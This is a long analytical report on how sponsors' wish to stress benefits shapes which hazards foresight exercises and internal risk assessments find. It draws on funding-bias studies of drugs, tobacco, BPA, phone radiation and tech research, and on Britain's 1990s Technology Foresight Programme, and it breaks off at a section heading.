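# How pressure from sponsors to stress benefits affects which hazards are found

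## Foresight exercises, risk assessments and the people who pay for them

Technology foresight is an organized attempt to think through how technologies may develop and what effects they may have, usually to inform policy or strategy. Japan has run large national foresight surveys roughly every five years since 1971, as Plekhanov and Lim (2025) recount in *Technology Foresight and Technology Assessment for Sustainable Development*, and European governments took up the practice in the late 1980s and 1990s. Some large companies have their own foresight teams. Companies and laboratories also assess the risks of their own work before they start a process or release a product. Whoever pays for this work, such as a ministry that funds research or a firm that hopes to sell the product, usually wants the technology to succeed. The question is whether this preference affects which hazards are found.

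The effect of sponsor pressure on which hazards are found is hard to determine. A hazard that nobody reported leaves little trace, often no document, until it causes harm, which may take decades. Nobody sees the report that the same experts would have written for a different sponsor. A reader of a favorable report therefore cannot easily tell whether the technology is safe or the panel was careless or nervous about reporting hazards.

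A sponsor here is whoever commissions or pays for an exercise, including an employer that commissions one from its own staff. The brief is the written or understood instructions that set the exercise's question, scope and purpose. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes hazards in *Steps needed to manage risk* as things that may cause harm; risk also takes in how likely and how severe that harm is. An optimism mandate is pressure from a sponsor to emphasize benefits, whether by instruction or through funding, careers and approval.

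A missed hazard is one that is absent from the final report, because nobody saw it, somebody saw it but rated it too low, or somebody saw it and did not pass it on. Suppose a company asks its chemists to review a new solvent. They may never think of the cleaners who breathe it at night, or they may think of them but estimate the dose far too low. Or they may get the dose right and write a memo, which a manager then leaves out of the file. A wider brief would help the chemists think of the cleaners, but it would not stop the manager from leaving out the memo.

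Plekhanov and Lim contrast classic foresight, which looks mainly for opportunities rather than hazards, with technology assessment, a neighbouring discipline that studies the consequences of adopting particular technologies. The main clients for foresight are ministries and agencies that fund research. Parliaments and governments commission most technology assessment, and trade unions or environmental groups sometimes do. Plekhanov and Lim add that their contrast is somewhat exaggerated and that the two fields have grown more alike. Still, a foresight report may have few hazards in it because of this division of labour rather than pressure from the sponsor, although the sponsor chose which kind of study to commission.

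### How a foresight exercise runs

*Technology Foresight for Public Funding of Innovation* (Dannemand Andersen, Bevolo, Ilevbare and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four roles in a Delphi survey, a common type of foresight exercise. The sponsor is responsible for the overall framework. A steering committee represents the sponsor and acts as the project's executive board, a project team of two to six people does the work, and a panel of experts supplies the judgements. The sponsor is therefore represented throughout the exercise, which is normal project management and need not involve any pressure.

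A foresight exercise starts with its brief. *The Futures Toolkit* (UK Government Office for Science, 2024) tells teams to agree on a "scoping question" first and use it to frame every later step. In its example, a project could study the future of the car, of transport or of mobility, and a team that chooses the car is likely to miss wider changes in how people get around. A brief can also favour benefits unintentionally. In the same office's *Drivers of technological needs project* (2024), the sponsor wanted to map technologies to four strategic goals, including health and life sciences, and national security and defence. Experts given that task will explain what a technology is good for. They may mention dangers, but they have not been asked about them. Cuhls (2020), in *Horizon Scanning in Foresight*, argues that fixing a strategy in advance closes the discussion of the long-term future,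 and that it is difficult to open participants' minds again later.

Project teams then recruit a panel, often by co-nomination, in which a small group of experts names others who meet criteria such as expertise, age or nationality. Whoever picks the small group has a good deal of influence over the full panel. A sponsor can pick that group or set the criteria. Its identity can also affect who joins, because some people decline invitations from certain kinds of organization.

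The project team also has to choose a method that fits the sponsor's budget and deadline. Three are common:

- Horizon scanning is a systematic search for early signs of important developments. In the version that the Government Office for Science recommends, up to ten people each write a one-page note a week on something new, and the team later places the findings on a grid of likelihood against impact.
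- Scenarios are stories about a range of possible futures, which planners use to see how a policy would fare in each. The Toolkit warns facilitators about groups that drift into utopia or dystopia, and suggests that they ask for the downside or upside of whatever the group has imagined.
- A Delphi survey puts questions to experts in repeated rounds. The answers are anonymous, and each expert sees the group's answers and may revise their own.

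Then the experts make their estimates, and a hazard can disappear at this stage even if the sponsor applies no pressure. In the Toolkit's Delphi, 12 to 16 experts each offer about ten issues. The team merges similar ones and sends the list back, and each expert marks a top ten. Only the issues with the most marks, perhaps 40% of the list, go on to a third round for scoring. A hazard that only one expert sees will rarely get enough marks to reach that round. The Toolkit does, however, advise teams to monitor low-scoring issues, since they may need more research or point to future controversy.

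The criteria that experts are asked to score also matter. South Korea's sixth national foresight exercise asked experts about 241 future technologies, and 2,147 answered in the first round and 1,617 in the second. Dannemand Andersen and colleagues list three criteria, none of which is harm: how important each technology was, what year it would arrive, and which government policies it would need.

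The project team drafts the report last, under the steering committee's supervision, and the sponsor generally decides who else will read it. Cuhls describes foresight as a cycle of four steps: gathering intelligence, making sense of it, selecting priorities and implementing them. The second step includes testing how well the findings fit the user's criteria and strategy. This keeps reports useful, but a finding that fits nobody's strategy is unlikely to reach the final text.

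### How an organization assesses its own risks

An internal risk assessment has the same basic structure but involves fewer people. An employer decides which activity to assess. Staff look for hazards and estimate how likely and how bad the harm would be, someone decides on controls, and staff record the result and review it later. British employers with five or more workers must record their significant findings, according to HSE. They must control risks only as far as is "reasonably practicable", which means weighing the risk against the money, time or trouble of controlling it. The employer, as sponsor, pays for the assessment, the assessors' salaries and whatever controls they recommend, so a higher estimate of risk can cost it money directly.

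Developers of advanced AI systems are a current example, and their self-assessments carry legal weight. The research organization GovAI points out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the companies' own safety frameworks served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. Such an assessment can be a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) recommends safety cases for models that a company's staff use internally, each arguing that internal use adds no meaningful risk beyond what publicly available systems and tools already pose. Choosing this baseline excludes hazards that public models already share. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, takes a broader approach in its periodic Risk Reports. Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling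 Policy v3* that the reports aim to be candid about absolute risk, even where a model adds little to it.

Companies mostly judge the safety case themselves, too. Google DeepMind's framework allows large deployments only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the safety case adequate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the company 10% for internal audit because the framework does not specify which body checks adherence to it or what keeps that body independent. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires each signatory to assign responsibility for assessing its own risk processes, and *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) notes that the code puts no direct duty on an outside assurer.

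In April 2026 Anthropic authorized its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, to request external review of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. This gave management less control over who reviews the reports. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has separate rules on what the company may redact when it publishes.

### Instructions, incentives and ordinary optimism

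Pressure to stress benefits is easiest to recognise when somebody puts it in writing, as when Google asked some of its researchers to strike a positive tone. Most of the pressure is probably unstated. A consultant who hopes for next year's contract, or a toxicologist whose promotion depends on the product division, can work out what the sponsor would like without being told. This may affect the report in the same way as an explicit instruction, but it leaves no written evidence, and the people involved may sincerely deny that anybody influenced them.

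Experts can also be over-optimistic without pressure from a sponsor. Dannemand Andersen and colleagues call experts' over-optimism well documented and recommend a panel with varied backgrounds as the remedy. Part of it is desirability bias, the tendency to judge an event more likely because one wants it to happen. People who have worked on a technology for twenty years tend to want it to succeed, whoever pays for the survey. In principle, one could isolate the experts' own optimism by keeping the same experts and changing the sponsor, but in practice it mixes with the sponsor's influence because a sponsor can hire enthusiasts. The report then comes out as the sponsor would have liked, even though every panellist gives an honest opinion.

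Some interested parties want to hear about hazards. Plekhanov and Lim mention a British foresight exercise on flooding whose analyses fed into the insurance industry's strategic planning. Insurers pay for flood damage, so they want early warning of it. The food industry reacted less warmly to an exercise on obesity. A manufacturer also has some reason to learn of a defect before its customers do. Industry funding is therefore only a rough proxy for pressure towards optimism, and the direction of the pressure needs to be established case by case.

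### The chance that a hazard reaches the reader

Simple accounting helps to keep the stages apart. For a hazard that is real:

P(reaches the reader) = P(in scope) × P(noticed) × P(rated seriously) × P(passed upward) × P(published)

Each factor is the chance that a hazard gets through that stage, given that it got through the earlier ones. The first two factors account for hazards that nobody saw, the third for hazards that somebody rated too low, and the last two for hazards that somebody saw but did not pass on. If every factor is 0.8, the result is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, so the organization loses about two in three hazards.

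The numbers are illustrative and not based on data, but the effects of multiplying them hold more generally. Mild pressure at every stage does more damage than one might guess. Cutting each factor by a tenth, from 0.8 to 0.72, lowers the result from 0.33 to 0.19. Repairing a single stage helps only modestly. With a perfect channel for staff warnings, "passed upward" becomes 1 and the result rises from 0.33 to 0.41.

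The stages are not independent, because the same sponsor stands behind all of them. If half of sponsors tolerate bad news and the other half resist it, a hazard might have a 0.95 chance of passing each stage with the first group and a 0.65 chance with the second. After five stages, 77% of hazards would reach the first group's readers and 12% would reach the second's, an average of 44%. Multiplying the average chance of 0.8 across the five stages gives only 33%, which matches neither group and is too low overall. Stages also affect one another over time, since staff who have seen one memo dropped may stop looking for the next hazard.

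The formula leaves out false alarms. A team that reports every conceivable danger scores a perfect 1, and its readers soon stop reading.

### What would count as evidence

The most common evidence comes from comparing studies by funder. Researchers collect many studies of a similar question, group them by who paid, and count how often each group's conclusions favour the product. This can show that results differ with funding, but not easily why, because companies may fund studies of their better products or choose questions less likely to reveal problems, as well as put pressure on authors. Comparisons that count only published studies also miss anything a sponsor kept from being published.

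Another approach is to check forecasts later. The Korean panel predicted when its technologies would arrive, so someone can eventually check whether it was right. Forecasts of danger are harder to check. A warning that people heed looks like a false alarm afterwards, and when accidents are rare, it takes a long time to tell good estimates from bad ones. If the true chance of an accident is 1% a year, the chance of ten years without one is about 90%; if it is 0.1% a year, the chance is about 99%. A decade without an accident therefore hardly helps to distinguish an engineer's estimate from one ten times more optimistic.

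Inquiries after accidents uncover evidence that is missing from published work, because investigators with legal powers can read memos, question managers and find out who failed to pass on a warning. But nobody convenes an inquiry into a company that ignored the same sort of warning and had no accident, so the cases studied are a biased sample. Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they looked at the time.

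Experiments that change who pays, and randomly assign firms to each arrangement, come closest to showing cause. One did this with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Such experiments are rare and need measurable hazards. An auditor who misreports smoke from a known chimney is in a somewhat different position from a panel that has to imagine hazards nobody has identified yet.

Comparisons by funder often use a risk ratio, which is the frequency of an outcome in one group divided by its frequency in another. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and "risk" here means only frequency. Suppose 80 of 100 company-funded studies favour a product, compared with 60 of 100 independent ones. The risk ratio for favourable results is 0.80 / 0.60, or 1.33. For unfavourable results it is 0.20 / 0.40, or 0.5. Both figures are correct, but the second is more informative about missed hazards because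 unfavourable results are the ones that could reveal them.

A confidence interval shows how far chance alone could have moved the ratio. To calculate the usual 95% interval, researchers take the natural logarithm of the ratio, add and subtract 1.96 standard errors, and convert the results back to ratios. In this example the standard error is √(1/80 − 1/100 + 1/60 − 1/100), about 0.096, and the interval runs from 1.11 to 1.61. If researchers repeated the whole study many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true ratio. With only 20 studies in each group and the same percentages, the interval would run from 0.88 to 2.03. Because that range includes 1, the data would be compatible with either no difference or a doubling. More studies would narrow the interval, but they wouldn't reduce the bias from a company's habit of testing its better products.

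## What studies of research funding have measured

Most comparisons of studies by funder come from medicine, where trials of similar drugs are similar enough to compare and most reports name the sponsor. Researchers have published hundreds of these comparisons since the mid-1990s, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Cochrane, an international organization that reviews medical evidence, has combined 75 of them, covering more than 8,000 trials.

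### Drug and device trials

The review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) compared studies that the maker of the drug or device wholly or partly ran or paid for with studies that had other sponsors. The table gives the pooled risk ratios.

| Outcome | Risk ratio, industry against other sponsors | 95% interval | Papers pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy results favour the product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
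| Harms results favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

If 60% of independent studies favour a product, a ratio of 1.27 means that about 76% of industry studies do, so the share with disappointing results falls from 40% to about 24%. The ratio of 0.83 is for agreement between a study's conclusions and its own results. If the two matched in 90% of independent studies, they would match in about 75% of industry ones.

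Lundh and colleagues graded the evidence as moderate for efficacy, low for conclusions and very low for harms. Another 19 papers compared the size of the drugs' effects but reported their data too differently to pool. The review therefore shows how often results favour the sponsor but gives little information about the size of the advantage.

The 2017 edition of the Cochrane review used searches that ended in 2015, and the 2018 journal version by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues has the same figures. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena and colleagues, 2023) provides more recent data. Results favoured the sponsor in 279 of 303 trials funded by industry alone (92%) and in 85 of 106 funded jointly by industry and others (80%). Industry helped fund both groups, so the gap between industry-funded and fully independent trials could be larger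 or smaller than the difference between these two groups.

### Why the harms figure settles nothing

The harms ratio matters most for missed hazards, and it is the weakest estimate in the table. Its interval runs from about a third less often to nearly three times as often. That range includes 1, so there may be no difference between funders, but it also includes 1.27 and 1.34, so harms results may be skewed as much as efficacy results and conclusions are. The phrase "no difference in harms results" in the 2018 abstract could reassure a hurried reader, but four papers of very low quality are not enough evidence to justify that reassurance.

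In the previous edition, Lundh, Sismondo and colleagues (2012) reviewed 48 papers and estimated a harms ratio of 1.87, with an interval of 1.54 to 2.27, which seemed to be solid evidence that industry studies make products appear safer. Five years later, the estimate was lower and its interval was about four times as wide on the logarithmic scale. More data normally narrow an interval, so the newer papers probably disagreed with the older ones, or the reviewers changed which papers they pooled.

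Comparing trials by funder is also a poor way to detect differences in rare harms. If a drug injures one patient in 1,000, a trial that gives it to 300 people has a 74% chance of including no injuries, whoever funds it. Many trials will therefore correctly report no injuries, which makes any measured difference between funders smaller.

Golder and Loke (2008), in *Is there evidence for biased reporting of published adverse effects data*, searched ten databases for earlier evaluations that had related industry funding to reported side effects. They concluded that funding may not be a major threat to the raw data on adverse effects, but they were concerned about how industry-funded authors interpreted those data. This fits the Cochrane finding on mismatched conclusions. A paper's tables can report a side effect at its correct frequency while the abstract, which is the part most people read,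 understates the hazard by calling the drug well tolerated.

### Why standard quality checks missed the bias

Reviewers of medical evidence routinely score trials for risk of bias. They check whether the researchers assigned patients at random, hid the next assignment from the staff enrolling them, followed patients to the end and reported the outcomes they had planned to report. Lundh and colleagues found no difference between industry-funded and other studies on any of these. The industry-funded studies did better on blinding, which means keeping people unaware of who receives which treatment.

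An earlier review by Lexchin and colleagues (2003), *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality*, reached much the same result. It reported an odds ratio of 4.05 for results favouring the sponsor, with an interval of 2.98 to 5.51. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio compares the odds in two groups. If 60% of independent studies favour a product, the odds are 1.5. Multiplying by 4.05 gives odds of about 6.1 for industry-funded studies, which means about 86% of them would favour the product. Researchers also examined methods in 13 studies, but none found that industry-funded work was of poorer quality.

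Checks on trial quality assess whether a trial answers its question reliably, but a sponsor can influence the choice of question. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a 2006 overview of clinical trials in which most industry-funded trials compared the drug with a placebo, another of the company's own drugs or a different dose of the same drug. The article notes that companies thereby avoid testing their drugs against rivals that might be as good or better. For example, a flawless trial could show that a new painkiller works better than a placebo without showing whether it is safer than the cheap one doctors already prescribe.

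Quality scores also cannot cover unpublished trials. Rising, Bacchetti and Bero (2008), in *Reporting Bias in Drug Trials Submitted to the Food and Drug Administration*, compared the trials that companies had sent to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with what later appeared in journals. According to the summary in *Bias, Spin, and Misreporting*, a quarter of the trials were never published, and most of these had unfavourable results. The journal articles on the remaining trials left out a quarter of the primary outcomes. The companies had reported the missing results to the FDA, but doctors and patients did not have them.

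Lisa Bero, who co-wrote both the Cochrane review and the FDA comparison, told Medical Xpress (2017) that no standard tool counts industry sponsorship as a risk of bias in itself. Adding it would lower the ratings of good industry trials along with bad ones, but the ratings would at least reflect an influence that current checklists leave out.

### Studies in which the finding was a hazard

Drug trials mainly test whether a product works. A smaller group of comparisons covers research on whether something is dangerous, which is closer to the subject of this report.

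Conclusions in tobacco research differ greatly by funder. *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) covered 106 review articles from 1980 to 1995. Two assessors judged each article's quality without knowing who had written it. Thirty-nine reviews concluded that passive smoking is not harmful. People with tobacco industry ties wrote 29 of these, and people with no known industry ties wrote the other ten. After adjustment for quality, peer review, topic and year, the odds ratio for a "not harmful" conclusion, comparing reviewers with industry ties to those without, was 88.4. The confidence interval is very wide, from 16.4 to 476.5, but even its lower end is far larger than anything in the drug literature.

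These were reviews of existing research, and all the authors could draw on the same published evidence of harm. They disagreed because they selected and weighed it differently. Internal documents that tobacco companies had to release after lawsuits show that some of this was deliberate. In *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*, Bero quotes notes of a 1988 industry meeting that describe teams of scientists whose work would "keep the controversy alive". Lawyers and executives helped choose which projects to fund. Few sponsors go that far, so the tobacco figure is better treated as extreme than as typical. For medical reviews in general, *Financial conflicts of interest in systematic reviews* (Hansen, Lundh and colleagues, 2019) concluded that it is uncertain whether authors' financial conflicts are associated with the results.

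Bisphenol A, or BPA, is a chemical in hard plastics and can linings that can act like the hormone estrogen, though whether it does so at very low doses is disputed. Vom Saal and Hughes (2005), in *An extensive new literature concerning low-dose effects of bisphenol A*, found 115 published animal studies of low doses, and researchers had reported significant effects in 94 of them. Effect Measure's blog post *Trouble in the House of Plastic* (2005) quotes the paper's breakdown by funder, in which 94 of 104 government-funded studies showed effects and none of the 11 industry-funded studies did. Chance is not a plausible explanation, because if the industry-funded studies had each had the same chance of showing an effect as the government-funded ones, all 11 would show none only about once in 150 billion tries.

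Vom Saal and Hughes attributed much of the difference to study design. Many of the studies that found no effects used a strain of rat that they considered unsuitable for studying responses to estrogen. Some industry-funded researchers also ignored their positive controls, which are animals given a substance already known to cause the effect, to check that the experiment can detect it. A toxicologist who uses an insensitive strain can truthfully report finding no effect. Managers then have no evidence of the hazard to suppress, because the test was unlikely to reveal it.

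The same authors criticized a risk assessment that the American Plastics Council had funded at the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis. The assessors reviewed only 19 studies and called the evidence for low-dose effects weak. Their report came out after a delay of two and a half years, and new studies were appearing during that time, which may partly explain why the review covered so few.

*Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices* describes critically how regulators relied on a few industry-funded studies because the studies followed Good Laboratory Practice, a set of formal rules for conducting and documenting tests. Tyl (2009), who had directed some of the studies under attack, replied in *Basic Exploratory Research versus Guideline-Compliant Studies Used for Hazard Evaluation* that the critics had not discussed the different roles of exploratory research and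 tests that follow official guidelines. Toxicologists who defend the industry-funded studies have a serious argument, because new measures of harm need validation before a regulator can rely on them, and until then an exploratory result may be hard to interpret. Scientists have not settled which studies should count, and Leist, Buettner and colleagues (2024) were still calling for criteria in *Controversy on health-based guidance values for bisphenol A*.

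Mobile phone radiation gives a less lopsided result. Huss, Egger and colleagues (2006), in *Source of Funding and Results of Studies of Health Effects*, gathered 59 experiments that exposed volunteers to the kind of radiation phones emit and then measured such things as brain activity, hormone levels or symptoms. They counted a study as positive if its authors reported at least one statistically significant effect:

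- 4 of 12 studies that the telecommunications industry alone funded were positive.
- 9 of 11 studies with public or charity funding were positive.
- 10 of 14 with mixed funding, including industry money, were positive.
- 17 of 22 that did not name a funder were positive.

The odds ratio for industry against public funding is (4/8) ÷ (9/2), or 0.11, with an interval of 0.02 to 0.78. Adjusting for study size, quality and other features changed it little, but there were too few studies to adjust for more than one feature at a time.

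"At least one significant effect" is a crude measure, as the authors acknowledge, because it depends on how many outcomes a study measures. Suppose that phone radiation does nothing and that outcomes are independent. At the usual 5% significance threshold, a study of ten outcomes, the median in the publicly funded group, would still have a 40% chance of at least one false positive (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Some of the nine positive studies could therefore be false positives. The industry-funded studies measured a median of 17.5 outcomes, which raises that chance to near 60%, yet only a third of them were positive. The real chances are probably lower, because outcomes within an experiment tend to move together. Still, measuring more outcomes should have made the industry-funded studies more likely to be positive, and a smaller share of them were.

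The experiments also differed in ways that might matter. The median exposure was 180 minutes in the industry-funded group and 20 minutes in the publicly funded group. Three of the 11 publicly funded teams tested cognitive function, but none of the industry-funded teams did. Huss and colleagues left open whether the effects mattered for health, because a measurable change in brain activity is not necessarily a hazard.

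Industry-funded research on drinks has also reported unfavourable outcomes less often. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) describes an analysis of 206 publications on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. Of the 35 that tested an intervention, 16 were funded by industry alone, and none of these had an unfavourable outcome, compared with seven of the other 19. If the seven unfavourable outcomes had been distributed at random among the 35, the chance of none falling in the industry-funded group would be less than 1%.

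### Topics that sponsors fund

A sponsor can also affect which hazards researchers find by paying for work on something else. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a study of projects sponsored by the food industry, 40% of which concerned lack of physical activity as a cause of ill health and 10% of which concerned highly processed food. Inactivity does harm health, and all the projects may have been sound, but a reader of all of them would learn much more about exercise than about the sponsors' products.

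Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, looked for this pattern in 295 articles from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They searched public records for each author's links to Meta, X, Google and Microsoft. They counted employment, funding and collaboration with company staff within the journal's disclosure period of three to five years.

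They found such ties for 49% of the articles. Readers could identify a tie from the text, including the authors' affiliations, in only 20% of articles, fewer than half of those with ties. Of the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie. Of 80 academic editors who judged the papers, 34% had at least one tie, and none of the articles disclosed an editor's tie.

These percentages probably undercount ties to companies, because public records revealed only 14% of the years of company funding that the researchers found on editors' CVs. But the definition of a tie is broad enough to include a past collaboration with a Microsoft employee even when the new paper concerns only Facebook, and few people would expect that to change the paper's findings much.

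Bak-Coleman and colleagues grouped the articles by shared references to compare topics. Articles on mental health, political behaviour and social network analysis had ties at about the average rate. Ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and rare in research on platform dynamics, which covers the effects of the platforms themselves. If a recommendation system causes harm, work on platform dynamics is more likely to reveal it than an experiment on who shares false headlines. The authors could not tell whether company money had changed researchers' interests or had gone to people who already studied users. They compared topics rather than findings, so their data do not show that authors with ties play down harms within a topic.

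In a perspective article, *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) point out that Meta's researchers once accepted a benefit to well-being at p < 0.1, a lenient threshold for statistical significance. In a later collaboration on the 2020 US election, researchers corrected for the number of tests they had run. They found a 2.6% drop in votes for Trump among people who left the platform, with a raw p-value of 0.015. The corrected value was 0.076, which they treated as not significant, though it would have passed the looser threshold. This is suggestive, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues picked the examples to illustrate their argument, and correcting for many tests is good practice. A systematic comparison of thresholds for benefits and harms would be more convincing.

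The available counts for AI research mostly concern funding and citations. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and co-authors, 2025) covers 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Companies had funded about 10% of those published from 2018 to 2022, according to the papers' acknowledgements, which miss some funding. Of the company-funded papers, 12% had a high citation rate, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of those with none. The paper also cites an earlier finding that 59% of papers on AI's ethical and social implications in top journals had at least one author with financial ties to large technology companies.

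Neither figure shows whether company-funded authors find fewer harms. Testing that would require taking many studies of one suspected harm, such as whether chatbots make lonely users lonelier, and comparing their results by funder, as was done for BPA. The comparison would also have to account for unequal access to data. Companies control much of the data on how people use their products, so independent researchers may be able to run only weaker tests.

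### Whether the sponsor causes the difference

The usual innocent explanation for the drug results is that companies fund trials of better products. They drop weak candidates early, so the drugs that reach a large trial have a good chance of success, while a public agency may test an old or doubtful treatment. This could account for some of the 1.27. It does not work for hazards, because studies of a chemical such as BPA test the same molecule regardless of who funds them.

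A sponsor can get reassuring results without pressuring anyone by funding toxicologists whose usual methods rarely detect low-dose effects. Philosophers of science have modelled how this selective funding can shift a whole field. Counts of results by funder would look the same if the sponsor had instead pressured every author. Finding more hazards would require different remedies in the two cases, because protecting researchers from pressure doesn't change who gets grants.

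All the comparisons so far are observational. Nobody has randomly assigned funders to studies, the way the Gujarat audit experiment randomly assigned how auditors were paid. Studies with different funders may therefore also differ in ways that nobody recorded, and adjusting for recorded features cannot remove those differences.

The comparisons also leave open which side is wrong. Let *i* be the share of industry-funded studies that report a hazard, *n* the share among other studies, and *t* the share that unbiased studies would report. Then:

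n − i = (n − t) + (t − i)

The gap between independent and industry-funded results is the sum of exaggeration by independent researchers and understatement by industry-funded ones. Comparing studies by funder measures only this total. For phone radiation, the total is 49 percentage points (82% for independent studies minus 33% for industry-funded ones). The data fit equally well whether the gap comes entirely from understatement, entirely from exaggeration, or from any mixture of the two.

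Independent researchers can have reasons to exaggerate. In a 2010 paper on obesity research, Mark Cope and David Allison used the term "white hat bias" for distorting evidence to serve ends that seem righteous. Alarming results may also be easier to publish than null ones, and can help researchers win their next grant. Huss and colleagues write that the publicly and charity-funded studies in their own data may overestimate effects if those funders tend to support researchers with an environmentalist agenda. They also excluded one study because a company that sells radiation shields had paid for it. That company would profit from a finding of harm, so by the reasoning of this literature, its results deserve as much suspicion as a phone maker's.

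*Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* argues against treating financial and nonfinancial interests as equivalent sources of bias. It argues that everyone has beliefs and professional interests, but industry money amplifies the ones that suit the sponsor. This seems right, because researchers with strong convictions about plastics disagree with one another and answer to different employers, while all the makers of BPA gain from the same conclusion. The argument is weaker in a small field where nearly everyone outside industry holds the same view, because their errors would also point in one direction.

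The best way to work out how much each group contributes to the gap is to use evidence that does not depend on either group's judgment, and so far only tobacco research has come close to providing it. By 1986, the US Surgeon General and the National Academy of Sciences had both concluded that second-hand smoke causes disease. Bero recounts that a large European study in 1998 found a 16% increase in lung cancer risk for non-smokers married to smokers. The reviewers who called passive smoking harmless were wrong, and most of them had industry ties. Each group's contribution is less certain for BPA and phones. Among the phone studies, those with mixed funding had the highest quality, and their positive rate of 71% was closer to the public group's than to the industry group's. There were only 14 of these studies, so they are at most weak evidence that the industry group contributes more to the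 gap.

Much of the evidence also comes from a small group of researchers. Bero co-wrote the Cochrane review, the FDA comparison and the passive smoking study, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent studies would be. Other teams did the phone, BPA and drinks analyses and found results in the same direction.

### From finished experiments to judgments about the future

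People already suspected that passive smoking, BPA and phone radiation were harmful before anyone compared studies by funder. Without that suspicion, there would have been no studies to compare. This research can show that people underestimated a suspected hazard, kept a result from publication or chose a test that was unlikely to detect the hazard. It cannot show how often a sponsor's wishes keep anyone from thinking of a hazard at all. The work on food and social media comes closest to measuring this because it shows which topics sponsors do and don't fund, but even there the researchers had to know which neglected topic to look for.

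Sponsors can influence foresight studies in several of the same ways they influence experiments. A ministry can leave harms out of its brief, much as a sponsor can leave the rival drug out of a trial. A steering committee can approve an optimistic summary of a chapter that raises concerns, and a company can keep an internal assessment to itself. The result on quality checks probably applies to foresight too, since a Delphi survey can have anonymous answers, a high response rate and careful statistics but still cover only benefits.

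The effect sizes from drug trials, such as the ratio of 1.27, do not apply to technology forecasts. A trial's data limit what its authors can claim, and Golder and Loke's review suggests that sponsorship distorts the raw counts of side effects less than the prose around them. A forecast of what a technology will do in twenty years has no raw counts and consists almost entirely of interpretation. One would therefore expect a sponsor's preferences to influence it more, though none of these studies tested that. But a national foresight panel may be less open to influence, because it may have hundreds of members with different employers and the ministry that pays for it has no single product to sell.

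Comparing foresight exercises by funder in the same way would require dozens of exercises on the same question, some with sponsors who want the technology and some with sponsors who don't, but governments rarely commission even two. It is more practical to examine each stage of an exercise separately, starting with the brief.

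## How the sponsor's brief decides which hazards are looked for

A brief limited to markets and research priorities can keep a hazard out of a foresight exercise, even if the sponsor never forbids anyone to mention it. This effect is unusually easy to see in a British programme of the 1990s, because Danish researchers later went through its highest-ranked forecasts one by one.

### Britain's Technology Foresight Programme

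The UK Office of Science and Technology launched the Technology Foresight Programme in 1994. POST's *Science Shaping the Future?* (1997), a review by the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, gives its aim as tying public spending on science more closely to wealth creation and a better quality of life. Fifteen panels, each covering a sector such as chemicals, transport or financial services, addressed questions such as these:

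- What social, economic, environmental and market trends are likely over the next 10 to 20 years?
- Which areas of research best address those trends?
- How can public money best sustain a science base that supports national wealth and quality of life?
- Should the panel take regulation, skills, education and other factors into account?

None of these questions asks what a new technology might damage. A panel member could have raised pollution as an environmental trend, or argued that it lowers the quality of life. But the second question presents each trend as a reason for more research, so a panel that followed the brief would discuss pollution as a problem for technology to solve and might never ask which technologies would cause it.

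The Office of Science and Technology also made every panel run a Delphi survey. Each item described a possible development, usually in one sentence, and respondents marked how feasible or likely it was. This format makes it hard to report a danger. Someone who expects a technology to arrive on time and poison a river can only mark it as likely, and someone who thinks protests will stop it can mark it as unlikely, but neither mark records the pollution or the protests.

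In *Technology Foresight* (1995), the Royal Society's council welcomed the British government's Technology Foresight programme but criticized how the government had run it. The panels had less than 12 months from appointment to final report. The council blamed this haste for the panels being poorly briefed on their objectives and for "too little work on the important activity of generating alternative future scenarios". Hazards would naturally have come up in the scenarios, since a group that has to describe several futures will probably make at least one of them unpleasant. The council wanted the panels to finish the scenarios and then use them to review their recommendations.

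The council also objected that nobody had publicly debated how to divide the subject among the 15 panels, and that topics on the boundaries between panels had received too little attention. Hazards can be missed this way because many of them cross sectors. For example, a chemical company makes a pesticide, a farmer sprays it and a water company has to remove it, so three panels could each reasonably leave its hazards to the other two.

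The council worried most about uneven pressure to act on the results, rather than about hazards. It feared that the funding agencies under the Office of Science and Technology might feel forced to carry out as many recommendations as possible, while other government departments and industry did much less. It also mentioned anecdotal evidence that some panels' findings had been aligned with the interests of a single organization, but it gave no examples, and the complaint is too vague to support any conclusion about hazards.

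The programme's priorities also affected later research. By 1997, POST had found that absence from the panels' priority lists could ruin a field's chances of funding, and gave nanotechnology as an example. A toxicologist who wanted to study a danger that no panel had listed would presumably have had the same difficulty.

### How Danish researchers coded the British statements

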